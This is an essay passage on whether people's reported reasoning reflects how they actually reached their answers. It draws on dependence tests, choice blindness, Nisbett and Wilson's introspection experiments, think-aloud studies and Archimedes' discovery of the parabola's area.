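Siegel objects that people often don't know what they are inferring from. In one example from *Inference without Reckoning*, a customer queuing at a post office suddenly thinks that the clerk is kind. He is responding to her tone, her expression and the way she handles the parcels, but he couldn't say so. In another, a woman who usually eats three slices of pepperoni pizza stops after one, deciding that the pizza is yucky. Four things have influenced her: the pizza tastes salty, it looks greasy, someone she dislikes loves pepperoni, and she has lately felt the force of arguments against eating meat. A defender of something like the Taking Condition could say she senses that *something* about the pizza supports her judgement. Siegel answers that the particular features produced the judgement, so the vague sense doesn't explain it.

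Boghossian could refuse to call these cases inferences, and some of the disagreement is about what that word covers. But Siegel's examples make it hard to insist that a person who has reasoned can always report her premises. Siegel identifies what the pizza eater was responding to by asking what would weaken the judgement. It would weaken if the next bites were less salty, or if the grease turned out to be glare from the lights.

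### The dependence test

Arithmetic allows an exact dependence test, because a single line can change while everything else stays the same. Suppose that the woman and the schoolboy, whose sheets looked the same, both miswrite the first line as 284 instead of 282. The woman uses her lines to get the answer, so she adds 284 to 1410 and gets 1694. The boy still writes 1692, even though his lines no longer add up to it, because he remembers the answer.

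How the answer changes matters, as well as whether it changes. Boghossian's depressive would pass a crude version of the test, because he wouldn't have had the thought about suffering without the thought about fun. But if he thought that he was having only a little fun, he wouldn't conclude that there was only a little suffering. The woman's total, by contrast, goes up by 2 because the line went up by 2, and it would go down by 10 if the line went down by 10. When an answer changes to match the content of a step across several changes to that step, mere association is a poor explanation.

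A pocket calculator would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show that something infers in Boghossian's sense. That makes the test more useful for finding out where an answer came from, and researchers run versions of it on language models without first deciding whether a model is responsible for anything.

If the answer does not change, the woman may be relying on memory, or she may have a second route to it. Perhaps she also worked out 50 × 36 = 1800, subtracted 3 × 36 = 108, and got 1692. With 284 in the first line, her two results disagree, and she may keep the one from the second route. Her unchanged answer would not show that the two lines had no effect. An experimenter who knew about both routes could change both together, turning 1800 into 1802 as well, and the woman would then say 1694. On McCain's interventionist account of basing, we should leave backup causes aside, but a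 tester has to find them first.

The woman may also notice the mistake. Seven sixes are 42, so the first line has to end in 2. If she sees the 4, she may add 282 in her head and write 1692 without correcting the line. Her sheet would then look exactly like the schoolboy's, although her answer came from the multiplication. Covering the question once she has written her lines would make such corrections harder, and so would choosing a small slip, because 284 is easier to miss than 982.

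If someone changes an answer after checking the written steps, that doesn't show the original answer came from those steps. Suppose the boy says 1692 from memory, and his teacher then shows him that his lines add up to 1694. He may trust the addition more than his memory and change his answer, so the new answer depends on the lines even though the old one didn't. To learn how someone arrived at an answer, the tester has to intervene before they reach it.

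### Choosing a step and depending on it

People who argue about whether reasoning is "really" done in steps often confuse how the thinker came to try a step with whether her conclusion depends on it.

Suppose someone wants to know whether 8051 is prime. She notices that it is 49 less than 8100, and that 8100 is 90² and 49 is 7². Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), 8051 is 83 × 97, so it isn't prime. Her choice to try squares was a hunch, and she may only be able to say that it looked promising. But her conclusion depends on the difference being 49. If the number had been 8053, the difference would have been 47, which isn't a square, and she would have had to try something else.

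The schoolboy is the opposite case. He can explain that he wrote his two lines because his teacher wants to see working, but his answer doesn't depend on either line.

This resolves part of the disagreement that followed Pavlus's essay. The readers who pointed to hunches were talking about choice, while the commenter they were answering may have meant dependence, and both can be right about the same proof.

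An unreliable hunch does more damage when it replaces a step in the reasoning than when it only suggests what to try. If the woman's feeling for squares is usually wrong, she wastes an afternoon. But if she just feels that 83 times 97 must be 8051, without multiplying or checking the algebra, her conclusion is only as reliable as that feeling.

### When the verdict changes the arguments

In written multiplication, influence runs only from the lines of working to the total. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested whether it runs both ways when people make less clear-cut decisions.

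Fifty-four students first rated, from −5 to 5, how much they agreed with a series of separate claims, for example that the Internet is like a newspaper, or that it is like a telephone system. A few minutes later, they read about a software company, Quest, that was suing a shareholder called Smith for libel. Smith had posted a gloomy message about Quest on an investors' bulletin board, after which its share price collapsed and it went bankrupt. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well founded, whether it had caused the collapse, and whether the Internet resembled a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't. The students gave a verdict and then rated the same points again as arguments in the case.

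The analysis left out six students who switched sides partway through. Of the other 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith, and three-quarters were highly confident. Their ratings had moved a long way:

| Average support for Quest's side of the six points | Before reading the case | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Students who decided for Quest | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| Students who decided for Smith | −0.20 | −1.56 |

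Students' views on all six points shifted towards the verdict and became more correlated with one another. Before the case, only 2 of the 21 correlations among the six points and the eventual verdict were significantly positive, compared with 20 afterwards. A student who thought the Internet was like a newspaper now tended to think that Smith's message had ruined the company, though neither claim is a reason for the other.

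To test whether the students had made up their minds first and then changed their reasons to fit, Holyoak and Simon had told 30 of them to hold off deciding until another judge had ruled in a related case. While they waited, these students said which way they were leaning and rated the arguments. Then they learned that the other ruling wasn't coming and gave their own verdicts. Their ratings had already shifted during the wait, and they didn't shift significantly further after the verdict.

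Asking students which way they leaned might have committed them to that side. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) therefore gave the case to 50 more students and had half of them rate the arguments before being asked which way they leaned. They again found shifts while students were still putting off the decision. Two further experiments found shifts even when students were only trying to memorise or understand the case. No design of this kind can rule out that a student privately decides on the first page, but the shifts occur without a declared verdict or even an instruction to reach one.

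The students might instead have formed different opinions of the arguments as they read, and voted accordingly. Holyoak and Simon addressed this in a third experiment by changing the evidence. Of 80 students, 32 read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism of companies he invested in, and another 32 read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. (The remaining 16 didn't see the Quest case.) Quest won 28% of the verdicts in the first group and 78% in the second. The groups' views on points other than Smith's motive also diverged. Average support for Quest's side fell from 0.01 to −0.71 in the first group and rose from −0.27 to 0.93 in the second.

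Holyoak and Simon's most striking illustration is that a defendant's shady past could make the Internet seem more like a newspaper. Their evidence for that link is weak, because the two groups' final ratings of the analogy didn't differ significantly. The groups did differ on whether the message was well founded, but some of that difference is ordinary inference, since a man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have done it again. They also differed clearly on whether the message caused the collapse, and it is harder to see why his past should bear on that.

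The third experiment is a dependence test on one piece of evidence, and it showed that the verdicts did depend on that evidence. The students weren't just attaching arguments to a fixed verdict. But their final ratings are a poor record of how they reached it, because the emerging verdict was also shaping the ratings. Someone who ended up strongly convinced by the newspaper analogy may have found it only mildly appealing when she began to lean towards Quest. To find out how much the analogy contributed, an experimenter would have to change it and leave the rest of the case alone, which none of these three experiments did.

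The students may not have been able to supply the missing record either. In a smaller experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before they saw the case. Those who had decided for Smith recalled an average rating of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. Only 18 students completed this part, and the difference between what the two groups recalled fell just short of statistical significance.

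### Right before there was time to think

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* is 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. *Upon Repeated Reflection* reports that in one sample, 43.5% of people answered 5 cents and 53.2% answered 10 cents.

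According to a common account of such puzzles, which Bago and De Neys (2017) challenge, a fast, automatic process produces the wrong answer, and people who get the right one do so by correcting it with slower thinking. If so, people who answer 5 cents should have first thought of 10 and then corrected it.

Psychologists test this by asking for two answers to the same problem. People give the first within a strict time limit while holding something in memory, and the second after time to think. *Adieu Bias*, a study of training with French speakers, used this method. Before each problem, participants briefly saw four dots in a three-by-three grid. Remembering the dots was meant to use up the attention that deliberate thought would need. Participants gave their quick answer, picked out the dot pattern from four alternatives, and then answered the problem again in their own time. For one type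 of problem, they had 3 seconds to give the first answer, about as long as it takes to read the question and click.

Bago and De Neys (2019) reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1*. Many of the people who ended with the right answer had already given it under pressure, and fewer had switched to it from a wrong one. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that deliberate correction was also rather rare in four earlier experiments by the pair, which used other puzzles and hundreds of participants.

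So if someone who was right the first time later explains her answer with the equation, she probably didn't get it by slowly working through that equation. The result applies only to people who end up right, and it doesn't mean that most people's first thoughts about the puzzle are correct. In the sample above, more than half still answered 10 cents at the end.

A quick answer can also involve steps. Someone used to such puzzles could subtract the dollar and halve the remaining ten cents in a moment, even while remembering four dots. She might also remember the answer from having seen the puzzle before, like the schoolboy. Changing the prices would help to distinguish these cases. If the pair costs $1.30 and the difference is still a dollar, the ball costs 15 cents. A person who remembers only the old answer will say 5 cents, though one who remembers the method would still get it right. *Upon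 Repeated Reflection* used this kind of check, giving people altered versions and separately counting the answers that would have been right for the original.

Response times alone don't confirm the older account, in which people reach the right answer by correcting a first mistake. In *Slower is not always better*, people who got the bat-and-ball problem right took longer than people who said 10 cents. Some of them may have started from 10 cents and corrected it. But a person who thinks of 5 cents at once, distrusts it and checks it will also be slow, and her total time will look the same.

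The two-response method shows that her answer came before the checking, but not whether she would have kept it if the check had gone wrong. If she would have dropped it, her final answer depends on a step that played no part in finding it. To find out, someone would have to slip a wrong figure into her algebra and see whether she still says 5 cents.

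## What people can report about their own thinking

Someone who says 5 cents within three seconds may later explain her answer with an equation, and the two-response studies give some reason to doubt that she got it that way. The obvious way to find out is to ask her. Some of the readers who discussed Pavlus's essay thought that her reply would be worth little, because experiments had shown that people can't observe their own thinking. Set out in full, the argument is:

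1. In experiments, people often misstate what caused their answers and choices.
2. They work out their accounts from general beliefs about what would plausibly cause such an answer, and don't observe the process itself.
3. Everyday thinking is like the thinking in these experiments.
4. So when people explain their own thinking, they usually give a reconstruction.

The first two claims come from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), still the main source for this kind of scepticism. They accept that people are sometimes right about their own reasons. If a stranger hits a man and walks away, the man will say he dislikes the stranger because of the blow, and he will be right. But they think he gets it right the same way anyone who heard the story would, because being hit is an obvious reason to dislike someone. Showing that people's explanations are often true therefore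 doesn't refute the argument.

### Causes that people leave out

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People soon found solutions such as lengthening a cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most did not think of tying a weight to one cord and swinging it like a pendulum on their own. After several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving as he wandered around the room. The person typically tied a weight to a cord and started it swinging within 45 seconds.

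Maier immediately asked how the idea had come to them. Some said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even when pressed, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also shown some people a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found didn't help. Everyone who saw the twirling weight before the moving cord said the twirling had helped and the moving cord hadn't. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt that even the people who named the right hint had observed its effect.

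The stockings in Bortolotti's story come from one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. The researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs was the best quality, and people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair "ocean-moon" to make students think of Tide. Eight cues like this doubled the average share of students giving the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the word pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the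 box.

People also name causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

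These results are only limited evidence against people's reports about their own thinking. If 10% of students name Tide without a cue and 20% do so with one, about half of the cued students who named it would have done so anyway. A student who says she named Tide because she likes the box may therefore be right, and the experimenter can't tell. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the hidden influence may often have been only one of several causes, and not the most important. They also accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

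*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, makes a more basic objection to Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. It argues that the experiment tests whether people know the causes of their decision-making, when introspection (observing one's own mind) should tell them about the decision-making itself. A shopper might accurately remember feeling each pair in turn and finding the last one softest. She wouldn't know that it would have seemed less soft on the left, because she saw only one arrangement, and Nisbett and Wilson had to compare many people's choices to find the effect. This objection defends introspection by narrowing what it should reveal, but someone who asks the shopper why she chose that pair usually does want to know what caused the choice.

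### Reasons for a choice they didn't make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group of people had left something out, but not which individuals had. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to identify individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

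The participants spotted only 46 of 354 switches (13%) when they happened. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People who could look for as long as they liked did somewhat better, but switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot than switches between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

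Some of the explanations were false. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair, which only the other woman had. Other participants described the face they had chosen, praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch. The scores did not differ between switched and unswitched faces.

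The ratings show that a listener can't pick out the false explanations by how they sound, but they don't show that the ordinary explanations are false. Johansson and colleagues point out that a radical reader might now suspect the ordinary ones too. But two explanations can sound alike and have different origins, as the driver's do on her two evenings.

It is also possible that people notice the switch but don't mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, in a report carried by The Psychologist, that interviews afterwards had ruled this out. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), from a group at the University of Tübingen, reopened the question with a computer version of the experiment. In it, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped their choice on 8 of 30 trials. Only 10 said anything at the first swap, but after the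 experimenters explained the trick, 31 correctly identified that trial. Across all the swaps, participants reported 56% at the time and identified 84% later, with an average of less than one false alarm each. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they didn't report.

Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, but nine of them said later that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the wrong picture anyway. If they remember this correctly, they were making a case for whatever was in front of them, like Swati with her stockings, rather than confabulating.

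The evidence is weaker for faces, which the original study used. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants later identified only 29% of the face swaps they had not reported at the time. That may underestimate how many they noticed, because they later identified only 53% of the swaps they had reported. Even so, some people probably did miss the switch, and we can say only that the famous 13% detection rate exaggerates how many.

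The experimenter's behavior also matters. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). Presumably it is easier to tell someone that he has handed you the wrong photograph if he has already made mistakes. A reader commenting on IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* cites a 2013 experiment by Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, in which an interviewer helped people recall the moment of decision before they saw the switched photograph. Detection rose from the usual 20% or so to 80%. This suggests that people often have a memory of the choice but don't consult it when someone simply asks them for a reason.

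### Do people know more than an observer?

If people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, an outsider who asks the same question should give the same answer. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Different versions of the file mentioned or left out her good looks, her excellent academic record, a car accident and a cup of coffee she had spilled over the interviewer's desk. Some readers also expected to meet her. All the readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each of the five factors had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, read a short description of each factor and predicted its influence.

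Nisbett and Wilson report these correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Rating | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Both the readers and the outsiders were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that a good academic record counts. For the other ratings, the readers' reports had little to do with the actual effects but still closely matched the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups were applying the same common beliefs. They propose that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could say from a general description of the situation.

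This standard is useful for detecting special access, but a person can fail it and still be aware of her thinking. Someone watching a woman multiply 47 by 36 on paper could guess that she multiplied by 6 and then by 30. Her own report can't be more accurate than that guess, but she isn't necessarily guessing too. The standard can reveal awareness only when the truth is hard for an outsider to guess.

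The correlations are also fragile, since each compares averages for just five factors. Averaging also hides differences between readers. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant more and another like the applicant less, both could report this correctly even though the average effect was zero. Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of their studies used the wrong statistical tests. When these critics reanalysed the job-applicant data, they found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own thinking.

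Another experiment shows how easily people can supply reasons. It used the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. In its usual form, people see four cards showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number, and are asked which they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the vowel and the odd number, but many people choose the vowel and the even number. In 1976 Evans and Wason gave separate groups different solutions, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to justify whichever solution they had received, and were generally very confident in their reasons.

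Evans and Wason took this as support for their theory that people's accounts of their own reasoning are essentially rationalizations. But their participants hadn't reached these solutions themselves, so any justification they gave had to be a reconstruction. The experiment leaves open whether people who solve the puzzle also make up their reasons afterwards. It does show that a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence that the speaker used that reasoning to find the answer.

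Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared people with their observers much more thoroughly. In two of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent, described in a table by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and traffic nearby. Participants then said how much each feature had counted. The researchers fitted statistical models to each person's choices to estimate the actual weight of each feature, and compared these estimates with what the person had reported.

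The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies where people chose between homes, and 0.57 in a third where they chose between films. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Some reports were easy to give, because about half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature. Without the people who relied on a single feature, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films.

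The researchers then showed each of several hundred observers all of one participant's choices, and paid them for working out the weights correctly. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below what the participants had managed without payment. Nisbett and Wilson asked for this kind of evidence, and this test was harder than theirs because the observers saw the participants' choices, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders saw only short descriptions.

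Participants may have done better simply because they knew their own tastes. Someone who has always hated traffic noise can say that traffic counted heavily without having observed any of his 100 decisions. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for such private knowledge, though they thought it would rarely make much difference. Morris and colleagues found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers who resembled a participant in background did no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues think these results make the explanation unlikely but don't claim to have ruled it out.

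Participants were less successful at reporting how they had combined the features, for example whether they had used just one or ignored how large the differences were. Between 35% and 47% of them identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing, and they did only modestly better than the observers. People seem to know which features mattered to them better than they know how they combined those features to make a choice. So Nisbett and Wilson's second claim is too strong for choices like these, but it may be closer to the truth about how people combine the features.

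### From the laboratory to ordinary thinking

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they chose badly, because most of the influences they expected had no effect and many they had dismissed mattered. Even so, experiments designed to catch mistakes can't show how often people make them in ordinary life, and the sceptical argument depends on that frequency for its claim that people are usually wrong.

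People can also sometimes detect influences on their judgment that psychologists think of as hidden. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases. These included the halo effect, where liking a person improves one's opinion of their other qualities, and anchoring, where a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. Participants then said whether and how each bias had affected them. Their answers correlated between 0.3 and 0.45 with the actual effects, which indicates meaningful but far from full awareness. In the conference talk *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) reported that people could also introspect successfully on three classic visual biases, which most researchers had assumed they couldn't do.

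People who think that we make up our reasons often cite split-brain patients, whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his colleagues, including his student Michael Gazzaniga, showed that the separated halves can perceive and respond independently. Each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left half controls speech. A patient might therefore be unable to name a picture flashed on the left but still pick out the matching object with his left hand. Patients can also be unable to name an object in their left hand but still use it correctly. The psychologist Michael Miller told UC Santa Barbara that patients holding a comb in that hand will run it through their hair when asked simply to use it.

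The best-known demonstration that people invent explanations for their actions came from Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux in the 1970s. They showed a split-brain patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which produced this explanation, had not seen the snow. Gazzaniga later proposed that the left half contains an "interpreter", which, as NEJM Clinician describes it, tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons.

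Neuroscientists now disagree about how divided split-brain patients are. At *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), a split-brain symposium held by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Edward de Haan described two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. As the classic account predicts, they couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides of their visual field, but they could recognise things anywhere in it well above chance, whether they answered in words or with either hand. Miller then presented results from new German patients that support the classic account. Those with a complete cut showed strong effects of disconnection and no sign of unified control in a test that tracked their eyes. Eye tracking matters because a glance to the side can show a picture to both halves of the brain.

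If de Haan is right, we can't assume that the speaking half of a split brain has no information about what appears on the left. P.S. still gave the wrong reason for the shovel, so his case remains a good example of confabulation. But it is a weak guide to everyone else, because his brain had lost the connection that normally carries the information. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found no behavioural signs of disconnection in patients who had kept part of the corpus callosum, even when only a centimetre of its rear section remained. We need evidence from people with intact brains to know how often they lack access to their real reasons.

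### Thinking aloud

Most of the experiments so far asked people to explain themselves afterwards. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that such questions are the wrong way to find out what someone was thinking. They held that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, which stay briefly in short-term memory. People who say these thoughts aloud as they occur only have to keep talking, without working out anything about themselves.

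Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbal report:

- At the first level, people say thoughts that are already in words, such as the numbers in a sum.
- At the second level, they put other thoughts into words, such as an image of a shape turning round.
- At the third level, they explain their thoughts or give reasons, which means finding information that they wouldn't otherwise have had in mind.

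In a *think-aloud* study, the experimenter asks only for the first two. Participants practise on simple problems. If they fall silent, the experimenter reminds them to keep talking but doesn't ask what they mean.

Suppose a woman multiplies 47 by 36 in her head while thinking aloud. She might say "six sevens, forty-two", then "two hundred and eighty-two", and so on to 1692. If an experimenter stops her to ask why she started with the 6, she has to think of an answer. She may say she learnt to do it that way at school. That is probably true, but she has inferred it from what she knows about herself, and she may not have thought of it while multiplying.

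Delay also makes reports less reliable. Someone who has just finished a short task may still remember most of what she thought. After a longer task, she has to search her memory and may fill the gaps with what she would normally have done. When psychologists compared reports given during several tasks with reports given afterwards, they found a good deal of forgetting or fabrication in the later reports on every task.

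This account explains many of Nisbett and Wilson's results without implying that people can't observe their thinking at all. The shoppers weren't attending to the position of the stockings, so they had no thought about it to report. Maier's participants may have seen the cord move without thinking of it as a hint. Nisbett and Wilson say their studies don't show that people could never be accurate. To show that, they write, an experimenter would have to try things like interrupting people mid-thought or telling them in advance to pay attention to their thinking. Morris and colleagues told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which may be one reason the reports were accurate.

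Thinking aloud would be poor evidence of how people normally think if talking changed their thinking. In their review *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 comparisons, with almost 3,500 participants, between people who talked during a task and people who did it in silence. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy, with an average correlation of −0.03 between talking and performance. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than people who worked in silence. All kinds of verbal report tended to make people slower.

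The improvement with explanation suggests that asking for reasons can change how people think. Someone who has to justify each step may notice an error she would otherwise have missed, so the experimenter learns only how she solves problems when she has to explain them. When she is choosing between options, being asked for reasons may lead her to look for the one she can best justify instead of the one she likes best. People who must defend a moral judgement or a decision in court are under similar pressure.

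Some studies have found that thinking aloud makes people worse at recognising faces and at solving puzzles whose solution comes suddenly, perhaps because people can put little of either process into words. On average, thinking aloud leaves accuracy unchanged, but that doesn't show that people say everything that matters or that their answers depend on what they say. For example, the schoolboy who remembers that 47 × 36 is 1692 could recite the lines of working aloud as convincingly as he wrote them down.

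If the woman makes a mistake in a line she says aloud and her total is off by the same amount, that is good evidence that she used that line, just as in a dependence test. A recording with no mistakes gives no such evidence unless the experimenter changes the problem and finds that both the spoken steps and the answer change to match.

### Which thinking leaves steps to report

People can report mental arithmetic about as well as any kind of thinking, because they have to hold each result in mind to get the next one. The same is true when they follow written instructions or work through a list of possibilities. People can also report some of their thinking on harder puzzles. In one pair of studies, 201 people thought aloud over trick questions designed to need no arithmetic. They voiced second thoughts on most of the questions they got right, and voiced none on most of those where they gave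 the tempting wrong answer.

Remembering a fact is at the other extreme. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind, and you can't say how you found it. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who thought he could. He told them he had first remembered his uncle's surname, which happened to be his mother's maiden name. They reply that he still couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's surname. They distinguish intermediate results, such as the uncle's surname, from the process that produces them.

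If reporting a process required explaining every part of it, nobody could report one. The woman, for example, can't say how she knows that six sevens are forty-two. But we usually want to know less than that. If the acquaintance would have given a different name had his uncle's surname been different, then the surname was a real step in his thinking, and he reported it correctly. The professor's report about the monkeys is more doubtful. He may well have pictured them, but he said that the image and the solution appeared together, so the image may not have helped produce the solution.

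In the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, what clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said they relied on at least partly matched their actual judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that these experts were reciting rules they had learnt in training. They propose asking experts how much weight they give each factor before they see any cases, or asking what a typical colleague would rely on. If those answers predict an expert's judgements as well as her later report does, the report has added nothing. This is a sensible check, but a broker who recites a rule may also have consciously followed it, in which case her report is faithful.

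People can report the least about their hunches. The woman who used two squares to factorise 8051 could have told a listener each step as she took it. But if he had interrupted to ask what made her think of squares, she might have said that 8051 looked close to a square, and neither of them could be sure whether she was remembering this or working it out to answer him.

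## Proofs and how they were found

Someone who factorises 8051 may not know what made her try a difference of squares, and a published proof wouldn't require her to say. Most mathematicians leave out how they found a result, but Archimedes is a famous exception. In the third century BC, he wrote to Eratosthenes, a scholar in Alexandria, that he had discovered a theorem about the parabola by imagining shapes on a balance and had proved it by geometry only later. Both arguments survive, so we can compare them.

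### Archimedes weighs a parabola

A straight line across a parabola cuts off a region called a segment. The theorem is that the segment has four-thirds the area of the triangle with the same base and height. For the curve y = x² and the line y = 1, that triangle has corners at (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its base is 2 and its height is 1, so its area is 1 and the segment's area should be 4/3.

This is how Archimedes, in *Method concerning mechanical theorems*, found the ratio, put into modern coordinates:

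1. Draw the tangent to the parabola at (1, 1), which is the line y = 2x − 1. With the lines y = 1 and x = −1, it forms a large triangle with corners at (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −3). Its area is 4.
2. Draw an upright line at any x between −1 and 1. The part inside the large triangle has length 2(1 − x), and the part inside the segment has length 1 − x².
3. Imagine a balance with its fulcrum at x = −1. Leave the triangle's line where it is, at a distance of 1 + x from the fulcrum, and hang the segment's line on the other arm at a distance of 2. Length times distance is 2(1 − x)(1 + x) on one side and 2(1 − x²) on the other. These are equal, so the lines balance.
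4. The same is true for every x, so the whole triangle, left in place, balances the whole segment hung at a distance of 2.
5. A triangle balances as if all its weight were at its centre of gravity, which Archimedes had located in *On the Equilibrium of Planes*. Here it is 2/3 from the fulcrum. If the segment has area S, then 4 × 2/3 = S × 2, so S = 4/3.

At x = 0, for example, the triangle's line is 2 units long and 1 unit from the fulcrum, while the segment's line is 1 unit long and hangs 2 units from it.

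Archimedes told Eratosthenes that this argument does not demonstrate the theorem, though it gives "a certain impression that the conclusion is true". He didn't explain what was missing. The most likely fault is the fourth step, which treats an area as if it were made of lines with no width. This can give a wrong answer. If two right-angled triangles are both 1 high, with bases of 1 and 2, every upright line in the first has a partner of the same length in the second, yet the second triangle has twice the area. Archimedes avoids this error because both lines in each of his pairs come from the same x. Heath (1912), in *The Method of Archimedes*, explains that we can think of the lines as very thin strips of equal width, and the width then cancels. Heath thought the method would be rigorous enough for the mathematicians of his own day, although it hadn't satisfied Archimedes.

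### The proof by exhaustion

Archimedes had already published a proof in *Quadrature of the parabola*, which he sent to another correspondent, Dositheus. In that preface, too, he says he first discovered the theorem by mechanics. The book gives a stricter mechanical argument, using a finite number of strips with real width, and then a proof from geometry alone.

The geometrical proof fills the segment with triangles. The first is the triangle of area 1, which leaves a smaller segment on each side. Archimedes puts a triangle in each of these, with its third corner on the curve halfway across. Each has area 1/8, so together they add 1/4. That leaves four smaller segments, and the triangles in those add 1/16. In general, a triangle spanning a width w has area w³/8. Halving the width divides the area of each triangle by 8 and doubles the number of triangles, so every round adds a quarter as much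 as the round before:

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …

A modern reader would say that this infinite sum equals 4/3, but Archimedes never adds up infinitely many terms. He proves that if we stop after any round and add a third of the last term, we get exactly 4/3. For example, 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 is 63/48, and a third of 1/16 is 1/48, which makes 64/48. He then rules out every other area for the segment:

- Suppose it is larger than 4/3. Each new triangle takes up more than half of the piece it sits in, so after enough rounds the uncovered part is smaller than the excess. The triangles would then cover more than 4/3, but their total is always less than 4/3.
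- Suppose it is smaller than 4/3. After enough rounds, the total area of the triangles is closer to 4/3 than the area of the segment is. The triangles would then have a larger area than the segment that contains them.

Both halves of this argument use the number 4/3 from the start, so whoever constructs the proof must already know it. According to his letters, Archimedes first found the number with the balance, though a reader with only the geometrical proof might guess that he found it by adding up the triangles. The geometrical proof also tested the earlier result. The triangles add up to 4/3 regardless, so if the balance had suggested 5/4, his attempt at a proof would have failed.

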